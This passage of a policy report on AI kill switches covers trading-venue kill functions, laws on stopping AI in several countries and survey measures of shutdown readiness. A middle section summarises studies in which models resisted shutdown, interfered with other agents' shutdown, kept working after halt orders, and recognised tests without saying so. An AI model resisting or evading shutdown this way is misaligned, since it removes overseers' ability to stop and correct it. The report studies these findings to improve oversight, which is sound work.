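- Every year, the firm assesses itself and writes a validation report, which its internal auditors audit and its senior managers approve. The Dutch regulator AFM has a template for the assessment, with an entry for the kill function.
- As part of this, the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the past six months. These tests must not affect the live trading environment.
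- It also reviews and tests its business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm.
- It periodically tests its emergency contacts, including outside trading hours, to make sure that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The contact tests resemble the wholesaler's weekly alerts and are probably the most useful part, because they involve real people at inconvenient hours. But the firm does not have to drill the kill function on live trading, and the only time limit on the function is "immediately". The function also cancels only unexecuted orders, so completed trades stand, as the wholesaler's settled payments did.

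The trading venue has a second switch, outside the firm. Under the handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders and suspend the member's access. The equivalent for the wholesaler would be a bank that could stop the agent's payments without waiting for a call.

The American rule relies more on prevention and on certification by the chief executive. Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset limits, are erroneous or are duplicates. It doesn't mention a kill function. The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls are effective, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. According to the SEC, this certificate is separate from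 another compliance certificate that brokers' chief executives already sign. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. Having to sign gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the tests were run, but the rule doesn't set a pass mark.

The evidence on whether these rules work is mixed. Knight Capital was already subject to Rule 15c3-5 when its router ran out of control in 2012. Controls seem to have worked somewhat better in London on a public holiday in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. The cancellation worked, but people were again slow to act. British regulators fined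 the bank about £62 million in 2024, partly because internal alerts had taken too long to reach anyone who would act on them.

Two failures are weak evidence about a whole industry. Neither rule requires firms to publish their results. The European reports go to a firm's auditors and managers, and American brokers keep their certificates in their own records, so outsiders cannot calculate from them how often a kill function succeeds. Regulators can ask for these records, and could publish an industry-wide rate without naming any firm.

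### Whether models accept being stopped

Unlike a trading algorithm, an AI agent may read an order to stop and decide what to do about it if the order is sent as a message to the model. Researchers have tested how models respond.

The best-known study is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes its design. The researchers gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after an instruction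 that the shutdown took priority over everything else. The 97% figure that the study is known for is the highest rate across many variations in wording.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that this supports fears of a catastrophe. He notes that the study used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction. He also cites a reply by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instruction explained how to comply. These are good objections to a general claim about AI, but they matter less to a company that uses the one model that resists, or that has never checked whether its stop instruction is clear.

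AI agents seem more likely to interfere with a shutdown when several of them work together. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether 17 models would interfere when someone shut down another agent. According to Financial Express, the models interfered in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of the control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were involved. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but did not eliminate it. These were controlled experiments, and they don't show that an agent could defeat a well-designed shutdown. A team from two Californian universities had reported similar behaviour that spring, as described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other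 AI models* (2026). Fortune points out that many companies now have one AI agent supervise another. If the supervising agent is also supposed to stop the other one, the company should test separately whether it does.

A stop can also fail because the model carries on with its task despite the order. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents carry out a routine check of a server and sent them an order to halt after the first or second command. Two older OpenAI models never stopped in 40 trials. They mentioned the order in all 20 trials where it appeared in the conversation, but still finished the job, and never mentioned it when it appeared in the server's output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the order in the server's output.

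A second experiment compared asking models to stop with forcing them to stop. On a simulated task, six models stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials (23%), and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. In the remaining trials, the models kept going until they finished, sometimes taking several more actions. Munirathinam then added a small program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the stop order appeared, and it stopped all 120 trials. He notes that this was almost guaranteed, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked. The program would not stop an agent running outside the software it monitors.

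These are small samples from a single researcher. Zero stops in 20 trials, for example, is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 17% by the two-sided interval he uses, or 14% by the one-sided formula above. Some of the failures may also be behaviour the developers intended. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and tool output, and developers train models to ignore them, so an agent may disregard an order to halt in a server's output for the same reason.

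The same difficulty affects KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues' benchmark for stop signals on web pages. It gives agents 550 harmful tasks and measures how often they stop as soon as they meet the signal, excluding runs in which they had already refused. The best of four kinds of signal stopped them 47% of the time on average, and 98% in the most favourable combination of model and set-up. Averaged over all four kinds, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. Agents told to ignore such signals stopped much less often. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents stopped, not whether harm occurred. They accept that a stop signal would have to survive the defences that developers build against hidden instructions, so models may do worse on this benchmark as their security improves.

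KILLBENCH also shows that stop signals can halt harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Without any signal, agents using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks. They completed 22% with the kind of signal that was most effective overall, and less than 1% with a simple order to stop. A company that counted only successful stops would have preferred the simple order for this model, because it stopped slightly more of the harmful tasks.

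*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for redirection that gave six models 165 web tasks and changed the request about 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the new version of the task in about 55% of cases and Mistral Large 3 in 23%. Some of the failures must be due to hard tasks rather than agents ignoring the change. Most of the agents that adapted did so within about ten actions. If the wholesaler changed its agent's instructions partway through a batch of invoices, it would be sensible to hold the next ten or so payments for a clerk to check.

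The relevance of these studies to a drill depends on how the stop works. The wholesaler's pause command acts on the agent program, so the model's compliance hardly matters. It may matter in an ordered shutdown, if the program prompts the model to finish its current invoice and record what it has done. The model's rate of compliance then becomes part of p, and the wholesaler has to measure it for its own model and wording, and again whenever the developer replaces the model. The tests should also include runs in which nobody orders a stop, to catch scoring errors. Munirathinam's first scoring program recorded an agent as having noticed the order when he had sent none, because it searched for a word that also appeared in the name of the test account.

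### Models that recognise a test

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that Gemini's written reasoning often showed signs that it recognised the setting as simulated. It speculated that the shutdown notice might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to get round the notice and still solve the problems. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Lee and colleagues mention that audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found the model was aware that shutdown scenarios were evaluations but did not say so.

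If a model behaves differently in a drill than in a real emergency, the organisation's score could be too high or too low. It would be too high if the model stopped promptly in the drill to appear cooperative but would not stop in a real one. It would be too low if the model treated the drill as a puzzle and resisted an instruction it would normally follow. Nobody can correct the score without knowing which of these is happening.

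The wholesaler can reduce the problem by planting the fault outside the model's input. In the Saturday drill, the payment tool adds the wrong orders after the model has finished, so nothing in the input looks unusual. This wouldn't work for a drill that tests whether the model detects a fraudulent invoice.

The wholesaler can also collect data from routine stops. If engineers stop the agent for an update every two weeks, they can record whether each process ended when told to, and how long it took, 26 times a year. If a model stopped in every drill but in only 90% of these routine stops, the wholesaler would have reason to distrust the drills. Routine stops happen in calm conditions, though, when a model has little reason to avoid them. They are poor evidence about a model that has a strong reason to avoid one particular stop, and for that case the wholesaler would do better to rely on a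 control that the model cannot reach.

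## What laws require, country by country

A politician who calls for a law requiring an AI "kill switch" could mean any of four things:

- **Capacity:** somebody must build and maintain a means of stopping the system.
- **Duty:** somebody must stop the system in certain circumstances.
- **Power:** a public authority may order a stop.
- **Proof:** somebody must show that the stop works.

A country can have any of these rules without the others. If the law required only that AI systems can be paused, the vendor of the wholesaler's payment agent would have to supply a pause command, but the wholesaler could leave the agent running while it paid the wrong accounts. If the law only let a regulator order a stop, a company might have no way to carry out the order. And if nobody had to test the pause command, a company could comply with one that pauses only ten of the agent's twelve processes.

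### Seven binding laws among forty documents

Perez looked for capacity, duty and power in 40 documents on AI governance, including national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He found binding rules on stopping in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. The other 33 either don't mention stopping or only recommend it.

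Of the seven laws, only the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four deal with a service, an illegal output or a licence. California's law, for example, concerns the labels that identify AI-generated content. If a company licenses an AI system and removes its ability to add such labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the company must stop using the system. These duties do not apply to a system that labels its output correctly but causes other kinds of harm.

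The proportion depends heavily on which documents are counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem, and many others are voluntary. Counting the chatbot laws once and leaving out the voluntary documents, international agreements and a US executive order gives seven out of fourteen. Perez also excludes laws about older activities that now use AI, so the count omits California's deadlines for robotaxis. Many countries had no binding AI law to survey in July 2026, including Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

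### The European Union

Most of the AI Act's rules on stopping AI systems apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The wholesaler's payment agent would probably not count, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the wholesaler also bought an AI system to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, that system would count.

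Article 14(4)(e) requires the vendor to supply a system that the wholesaler's overseer can interrupt with a stop button or a similar procedure. It is the only provision Perez reproduces that requires the means of stopping to be part of the system's design.

Two other articles impose a duty to act. Under Article 26(5), the wholesaler must monitor the system using the vendor's instructions. If the wholesaler has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Perez objects that the vendor writes those instructions and the wholesaler gets no independent way to discover the risk. Under Article 20, a vendor that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

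Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national authorities:

- **Article 79:** if a system breaches the Act and presents a risk, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself.
- **Article 80:** the authority can check a vendor's claim that its system is not high-risk.
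- **Article 81:** once the European Commission finds one country's measure against a non-compliant system justified, every other member state must act against that system too.
- **Article 82:** the authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.
- **Article 83:** the authority can restrict or recall a system over persistent formal faults, such as missing documentation.

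A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. But these powers control a product's availability on the market, and none of them lets an authority use the stop button that Article 14 requires. Perez adds that the Act sets out who must notify whom, and in what order, but requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped.

Separately, under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is probably the EU power most likely to affect the wholesaler's payment agent, which depends on such a model. An order against that model would also affect everyone else who uses it.

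Article 9 of the Act requires vendors to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, which would include testing the stop button. The technical documentation must also assess the human oversight measures. However, the Act sets no time limit for stopping the system, and it does not require the wholesaler to repeat the test after installing the system among its own software and staff. A vendor could therefore pass by testing a copy of the system without involving the bank or the on-call staff, or reproducing the conditions of a Saturday night.

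Most of this is not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the one that shortlists applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Articles 14, 20 and 26 therefore don't bind anyone. Perez dates the powers in Articles 82 and 83 to August 2026, but authorities will probably have little use for them until the high-risk duties apply. The Commission's power over general-purpose models does not depend on those duties.

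### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea adopted a provision for the "emergency shutdown" of AI services in June 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request that a company activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

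But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company could receive a binding request to activate a function it doesn't have, and might argue that this is good cause not to comply. Perez also finds it hard to see how the power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law also funds research into how to implement emergency shutdown, which suggests that officials don't regard it as a finished tool.

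In most of the laws Perez surveyed, the regulated company decides whether the risk is serious enough to justify a stop. The two exceptions are Korea's request and a temporary power in Vietnam.

Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and deployers and users must report the incident and help. The authorities may also require a suspension whenever necessary, whereas an EU authority must normally wait for the company to fail to act before imposing its own measures.

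Vietnam's temporary power covers systems that were already running when the law took effect. Their operators have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authorities can have such a system suspended or shut down if they determine that it risks serious harm, even if no incident has happened. For newer systems, the power to suspend comes from a provision about serious incidents. The power to act before any harm occurs will therefore shrink in March 2027 and again in September 2027, unless legislators extend it.

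Chinese rules deal mainly with what AI services publish. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The 2026 rules on human-like AI services also require providers to limit or stop a service that faces a major security threat. Providers must set security requirements in advance for closing a service down, and warn users before closing it.

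Fines under the 2026 rules are capped at 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), even when users' lives or health have been harmed. Such a fine would hardly deter a large company, so the main threat is an order to close the service. The rules could stop a chatbot quickly, but they would hardly affect the wholesaler's agent, which sends money to the wrong people without producing illegal content.

### American law and the Fable 5 directive

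The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

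The government used an export-control directive to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn in June. Perez notes that it has published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, both models would have stayed available to Americans, however dangerous the models were. The directive is therefore poor evidence that the government can stop a dangerous model at home.

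State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority power to stop the model. The thirteen chatbot laws require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation.

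### American proposals

| Proposal | What a company would have to be able to stop | Who would decide | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control | The developer, under conditions stated in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Model output, user access, particular accounts or patterns of use, and the whole system | The developer, or the Department of Homeland Security after an incident | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
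| AI Emergency Button Act | Any advanced model sold in the US | The developer | Senate shortcut blocked on 16 September 2026; House version introduced on 24 September |
| California's executive order | Left to a panel of experts | Left to the panel | Signed on 18 September 2026 |

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was unusual in recognising that a shutdown can do harm. It would have required developers to consider, before stopping a model, whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have required a yearly independent audit of each developer's compliance, including its ability to carry out a full shutdown.

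The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop their models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

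A loss of control over an AI system is one of the incidents that could lead to an order under the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, yet it is unclear whether the bill would have applied to that incident, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even if the bill had applied, a company could have met the 15-day reporting deadline and still reported too late to limit an attack that spread within hours.

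The bill's measures also act only on the developer's side, so they would not hold back a payment already queued in the wholesaler's agent program. Perez adds that the bill does not specify the order in which a company should apply the measures.

A government order to stop an AI system may also have to withstand a legal challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deep-water drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. A company could make the same objection if the government shut down its whole family of models because one version had failed, so officials would need evidence about each version as well as a way to shut it down.

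Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the companies in control of the switch. He tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name (ITPro, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Paul is right that a duty covering every AI system would be too broad, but a threshold such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would deal with much of his objection.

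California is reconsidering the idea that Newsom rejected. The Indian Express (2026) reports that his executive order of 18 September sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide, and that the panel must consider a kill switch as one option. Gulf News reported that Newsom also wants recommendations on continuing independent checks that emergency shutoffs work. Such checks would come closer to proving that a shutoff works than anything in American AI law today. But the order only seeks advice, so California would still need a new law or regulation before any company had to build or test a shutoff.

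Congress could limit what California can require of AI developers. As introduced, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits. This might rule out mandatory independent checks of shutoffs. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, who had not agreed to the changes.

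Other bills would pause the development of AI instead of stopping systems in use. One of them, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems until a new federal department had established safety rules. Read literally, the bill might also prevent a developer from retraining a faulty model that customers were using.

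Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won both houses in November, and Lieu will join their House leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes growing bipartisan support for several kinds of AI law, including kill-switch mandates, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

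### The United Kingdom and models that run elsewhere

In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for a legal power to switch off AI in an emergency. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off", according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*. It argued that blocking a model or closing infrastructure in Britain would not stop someone from hosting and misusing the same model abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a domestic switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States. Lord Clement-Jones, who raised the issue in the House of Lords, warned that neither the security services nor regulators have a specific legal means of forcing a shutdown quickly.

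The government's reason is good if the aim is to remove a model from the world, or to stop criminals abroad from using it against British targets. It is much weaker when an AI system does harm through tools and permissions inside the country. If an agent in a Leeds hospital began changing patients' prescriptions, cutting its connection to the hospital's records would protect those patients, even if the same model kept answering requests in Texas. China's 2023 measures allow this kind of local control. The internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign AI service that breaks Chinese rules.

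A British power of this kind would matter less often than its supporters may expect, because the hospital could usually disconnect the agent itself. The power would help if the hospital refused or could not be reached, or if the same fault appeared in hundreds of hospitals at once. The government would also need to know which hospitals used the model, and cutting them all off might do more harm than the fault.

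### How quickly regulators act: the Boeing 737 MAX

These laws specify who may order a stop, but not how long that authority would take to decide. One way to compare authorities is to look at a case where they all faced the same danger at the same time. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, less than five months after the crash of a Lion Air plane of the same type. China grounded the model one day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the European regulator two days after, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) three days after.

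This is a fairly good comparison because all three were dealing with the same aircraft and the same two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA could ground the planes without a court order, so a lack of legal power doesn't explain why it was last.

The regulators had similar but not identical evidence. The FAA said it acted on newly refined satellite data and crash-site findings, which the Chinese regulator did not have two days earlier. The agencies may therefore have needed different amounts of evidence, and a regulator that acts on weaker evidence will usually be faster but order more false stops. The faster regulators were right in this case, since the aircraft had a serious design flaw, but one case can't show how often any of these regulators would ground a safe plane. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later and required airlines to make specified repairs to each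 plane before it flew again.

An index could make the same comparison when a fault appears in an AI model that companies use in several countries. For each authority, it would record what evidence arrived, when it arrived, when the authority ordered a stop, and when somebody confirmed that the system had stopped. The results should include any authority that lacks the power to order a stop, marked "no power", because leaving it out would make its country look no worse than the others.

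The legal deadlines suggest that AI regulators could be slower than the aviation regulators were. If an EU authority had found a dangerous AI system in breach of the Act on 11 March 2019 and allowed the maximum of 15 working days, the company would have had until 1 April to act, though the authority could have set a shorter deadline. The Fable 5 directive arrived less than a day after Amazon's report reached US officials, which shows that a government can act quickly even without a law written for the purpose.

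### The four questions by jurisdiction

The table covers AI laws adopted by December 2026, including the EU duties that do not yet apply. It leaves out both bills and industry-specific rules. The last column covers only the provisions on stopping AI systems and, for the EU, the testing rules that apply to those provisions.

| Jurisdiction | Must the system be stoppable? | Must someone stop it? | May an authority order a stop? | Must anyone prove that the stop works? |
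|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers must suspend use if they suspect a risk; vendors must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act (same dates) | Yes, by withdrawal or recall; the Commission can also have general-purpose models withdrawn | Partly: vendors must test before sale (same dates), but deployers need not repeat the test |
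| Korea | No, the minister can only recommend it | Only when an agency requests it | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to life or body, or to end a breach of safety duties | No |
| Vietnam | Not explicitly | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | Yes, when necessary after a serious incident; for older systems, also on a risk of serious harm | No |
| China | Not explicitly | Providers must stop illegal output, and limit or stop human-like services that face a major security threat | Yes, if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious | No |
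| United States, federal | No | No | No AI-specific power; export controls can bar foreign users | No |
| California | No | Only after a developer revokes a licence over missing AI labels | Only through a court, to enforce that revocation | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No AI-specific power | No |

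## Existing measures and what a comparable one would need

Hardly any AI law requires a company to prove that it can stop a system, so the available figures come mostly from surveys, voluntary standards and scoring schemes. A bank could not use any of these to find out whether the wholesaler can pause its payment agent within 15 minutes, but several contain parts of a better measure.

### What people believe about their own systems

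The most widely quoted figures come from a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. Of more than 3,400 people in these fields worldwide, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA does not account for the remaining 5%. Among its 681 respondents in Europe, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

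ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. In the full results, which ISACA (2026) published in May, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process.

It is less clear how many organisations have a process they don't test. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that only 20% have "any sort of process". If that includes the 12%, three in five organisations with a process test it regularly. If the 20% are a separate group with an untested process, 32% have a process and fewer than two in five of those test it. The magazine's wording fits the first reading better. Norton (2026), in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, also cites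 the 12% without the condition that the process be documented, although he is vice chair of ISACA's board.

All these figures record what respondents believe, and nobody timed a stop. An auditor who answered "don't know" may work for a company whose engineers pause their agents every week, while a confident security manager may never have tried to stop a system. The question, as ISACA summarises it, doesn't specify which system is being stopped or when timing starts, so one person may have imagined switching off a chatbot once ordered to, and another may have included the hours needed to notice a fault. Several respondents may also work for the same employer, so 12% of respondents need not mean 12% of organisations.

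The 56% figure is still useful because many of these respondents are people a company would call during an incident, and they can't plan around a stop if they don't know how long it takes. The poll also shows a gap between policy and practice, with about three times as many respondents reporting a formal, comprehensive AI policy (38%) as a tested shutdown process.

The European answers don't support ISACA's conclusion that most organisations might leave a compromised system running for more than half an hour, because respondents who don't know how long a stop takes may work for fast organisations or slow ones. The European figures also can't show that Europe is less prepared than the rest of the world. Even if the 681 respondents had been randomly chosen, the margin of error on 59% would be nearly 4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 59% and 56%. ISACA does not describe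 its respondents as a random sample. The headline figures for fast stops aren't comparable either, because one uses a 60-minute limit and the other a 30-minute limit.

A follow-up study could test the confident answers with unannounced drills. If auditors randomly chose 50 organisations from those that claimed to need less than an hour, and 20 stopped their systems in that time, the estimated share able to do so would fall from 32% to about 13%. Even without drills, a future poll could ask when the organisation last stopped an AI system and how long it took, which respondents could look up.

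Halting a system within an hour is also different from blocking a harmful action before it takes effect. An opinion article published by ISACA claims, without data, that most companies' AI deployments can log what happened but "cannot interrupt what is about to happen". It usefully distinguishes the software that decides whether an action may proceed from the software that enforces the decision. The wholesaler might have a monitor that correctly flags a payment to an unregistered account, but if the monitor isn't connected to the payment tool, the money still goes out. A survey could ask about the two kinds of software separately.

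### Standards that require documents

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, gives the fullest list of steps that should accompany stopping an AI system. In MANAGE 2.4, which covers deactivation, NIST suggests that organisations set thresholds for deactivating a system, plan backups, identify what else depends on the system, preserve evidence and establish criteria for putting it back into service. A wholesaler that followed this advice would probably have discovered that its agent and its payroll program shared a bank key.

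But NIST suggests that organisations regularly review these procedures, not that they carry them out and time them. Another item advises organisations to verify their contingency processes for deactivating systems, which is closer to a test. Neither item includes a stopping time. NIST is revising the framework and could make the results much easier to compare by asking organisations to record how long each deactivation took.

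Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, a company can hire an outside certification body to examine how it manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits. This is better evidence than the company's description of itself. However, the certificate covers the management system and does not set a common time limit for stopping an AI system, so one certified company could take four minutes to stop an agent that another would take four days to stop.

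Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) came closest to requiring a number, because product teams had to document how long a rollback could take to reach every endpoint. These were estimates, but an estimate is useful because people can later compare it with the actual time. If OpenAI had published such an estimate before April 2025, for example, outsiders could have compared it with the 24 hours the company needed to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

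The same standard contained most of what a drill requires. Teams had to define how they would test whether people could perform each oversight or control function "in realistic conditions of system use", then run the test on a nearly finished version and document the results. Microsoft didn't connect this rule to the rollback times, so a team could estimate a rollback at 30 minutes and test only whether an operator understood the override screen. Perez's criticism that the standard never requires anyone to build the capability applies to its rules for unknown failures. For predictable failures that a team couldn't design out, Microsoft did require a fallback and an estimate of how long it would take to put into use.

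Microsoft has since rewritten the standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new chapter on AI that the company deploys itself and mentions "reliable shutdown mechanisms" among its updated security practices. It also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, and 13 playbooks for responding to incidents. These numbers measure how much work staff did, and a company could double both without being able to stop an AI system any faster.

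The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS pays more attention to the harm that stopping a system can do. In its assessment catalogue for trustworthy AI, it asks developers to analyse scenarios in which they would have to shut down all or part of a live application. For each scenario, developers document why they would shut it down, who would do it and how, how they would make up for the outage, and how it would affect people and work processes. They then weigh these effects against the damage from letting the application run. The scenarios include harms other than accidents, such as discrimination that nobody can correct immediately.

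The catalogue would be a good way to set h, the harm a stop is allowed to cause. An ambulance service that worked through it would have to decide in advance who takes over dispatching. But the evidence is a written analysis, so an assessor could approve a plan that relies on two dispatchers who left last year.

### Grades and scores

Public ratings of AI laboratories combine much more into a single grade. For the July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The indicators fell into six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, but the ability to halt a running model was not one of the six.

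Such a grade is reasonable evidence of what a laboratory has promised and how openly it reports, but poor evidence of whether it can stop its systems. A laboratory could improve its grade by publishing a better framework without changing its stopping procedures. The index also rates only developers, so the wholesaler could choose the best-rated model and still have nobody on duty to stop it on a Saturday night.

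Ivey Business School in Canada offers a score for individual AI projects, and its ideas are closer to intervention capability. Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026) presents a framework by the management professor Hubert Pun, who compares AI governance to the brakes of a racing car. It has three dimensions:

- **Reversibility (R):** the ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure before it does irreversible harm.
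- **Stewardship (S):** whether a named person owns the system's outputs and can challenge them.
- **Criticality (C):** how much damage the system could do if it failed at scale.

Pun measures reversibility by the time taken to return a system to a safe state after somebody identifies a problem. This leaves out detection, which took 100 minutes in the wholesaler's case. His "survival window", the period before a failure becomes irreversible, is similar to harm time. This window is separate from recovery time, although the school's article says that recovery time defines it. A company might need two hours to recover from a failure that becomes irreversible after ten minutes. Pun's question for boards is better because it covers both how quickly the company can recover and whether that is fast enough.

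Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* rates each dimension from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

readiness = R + S + (1 − C)

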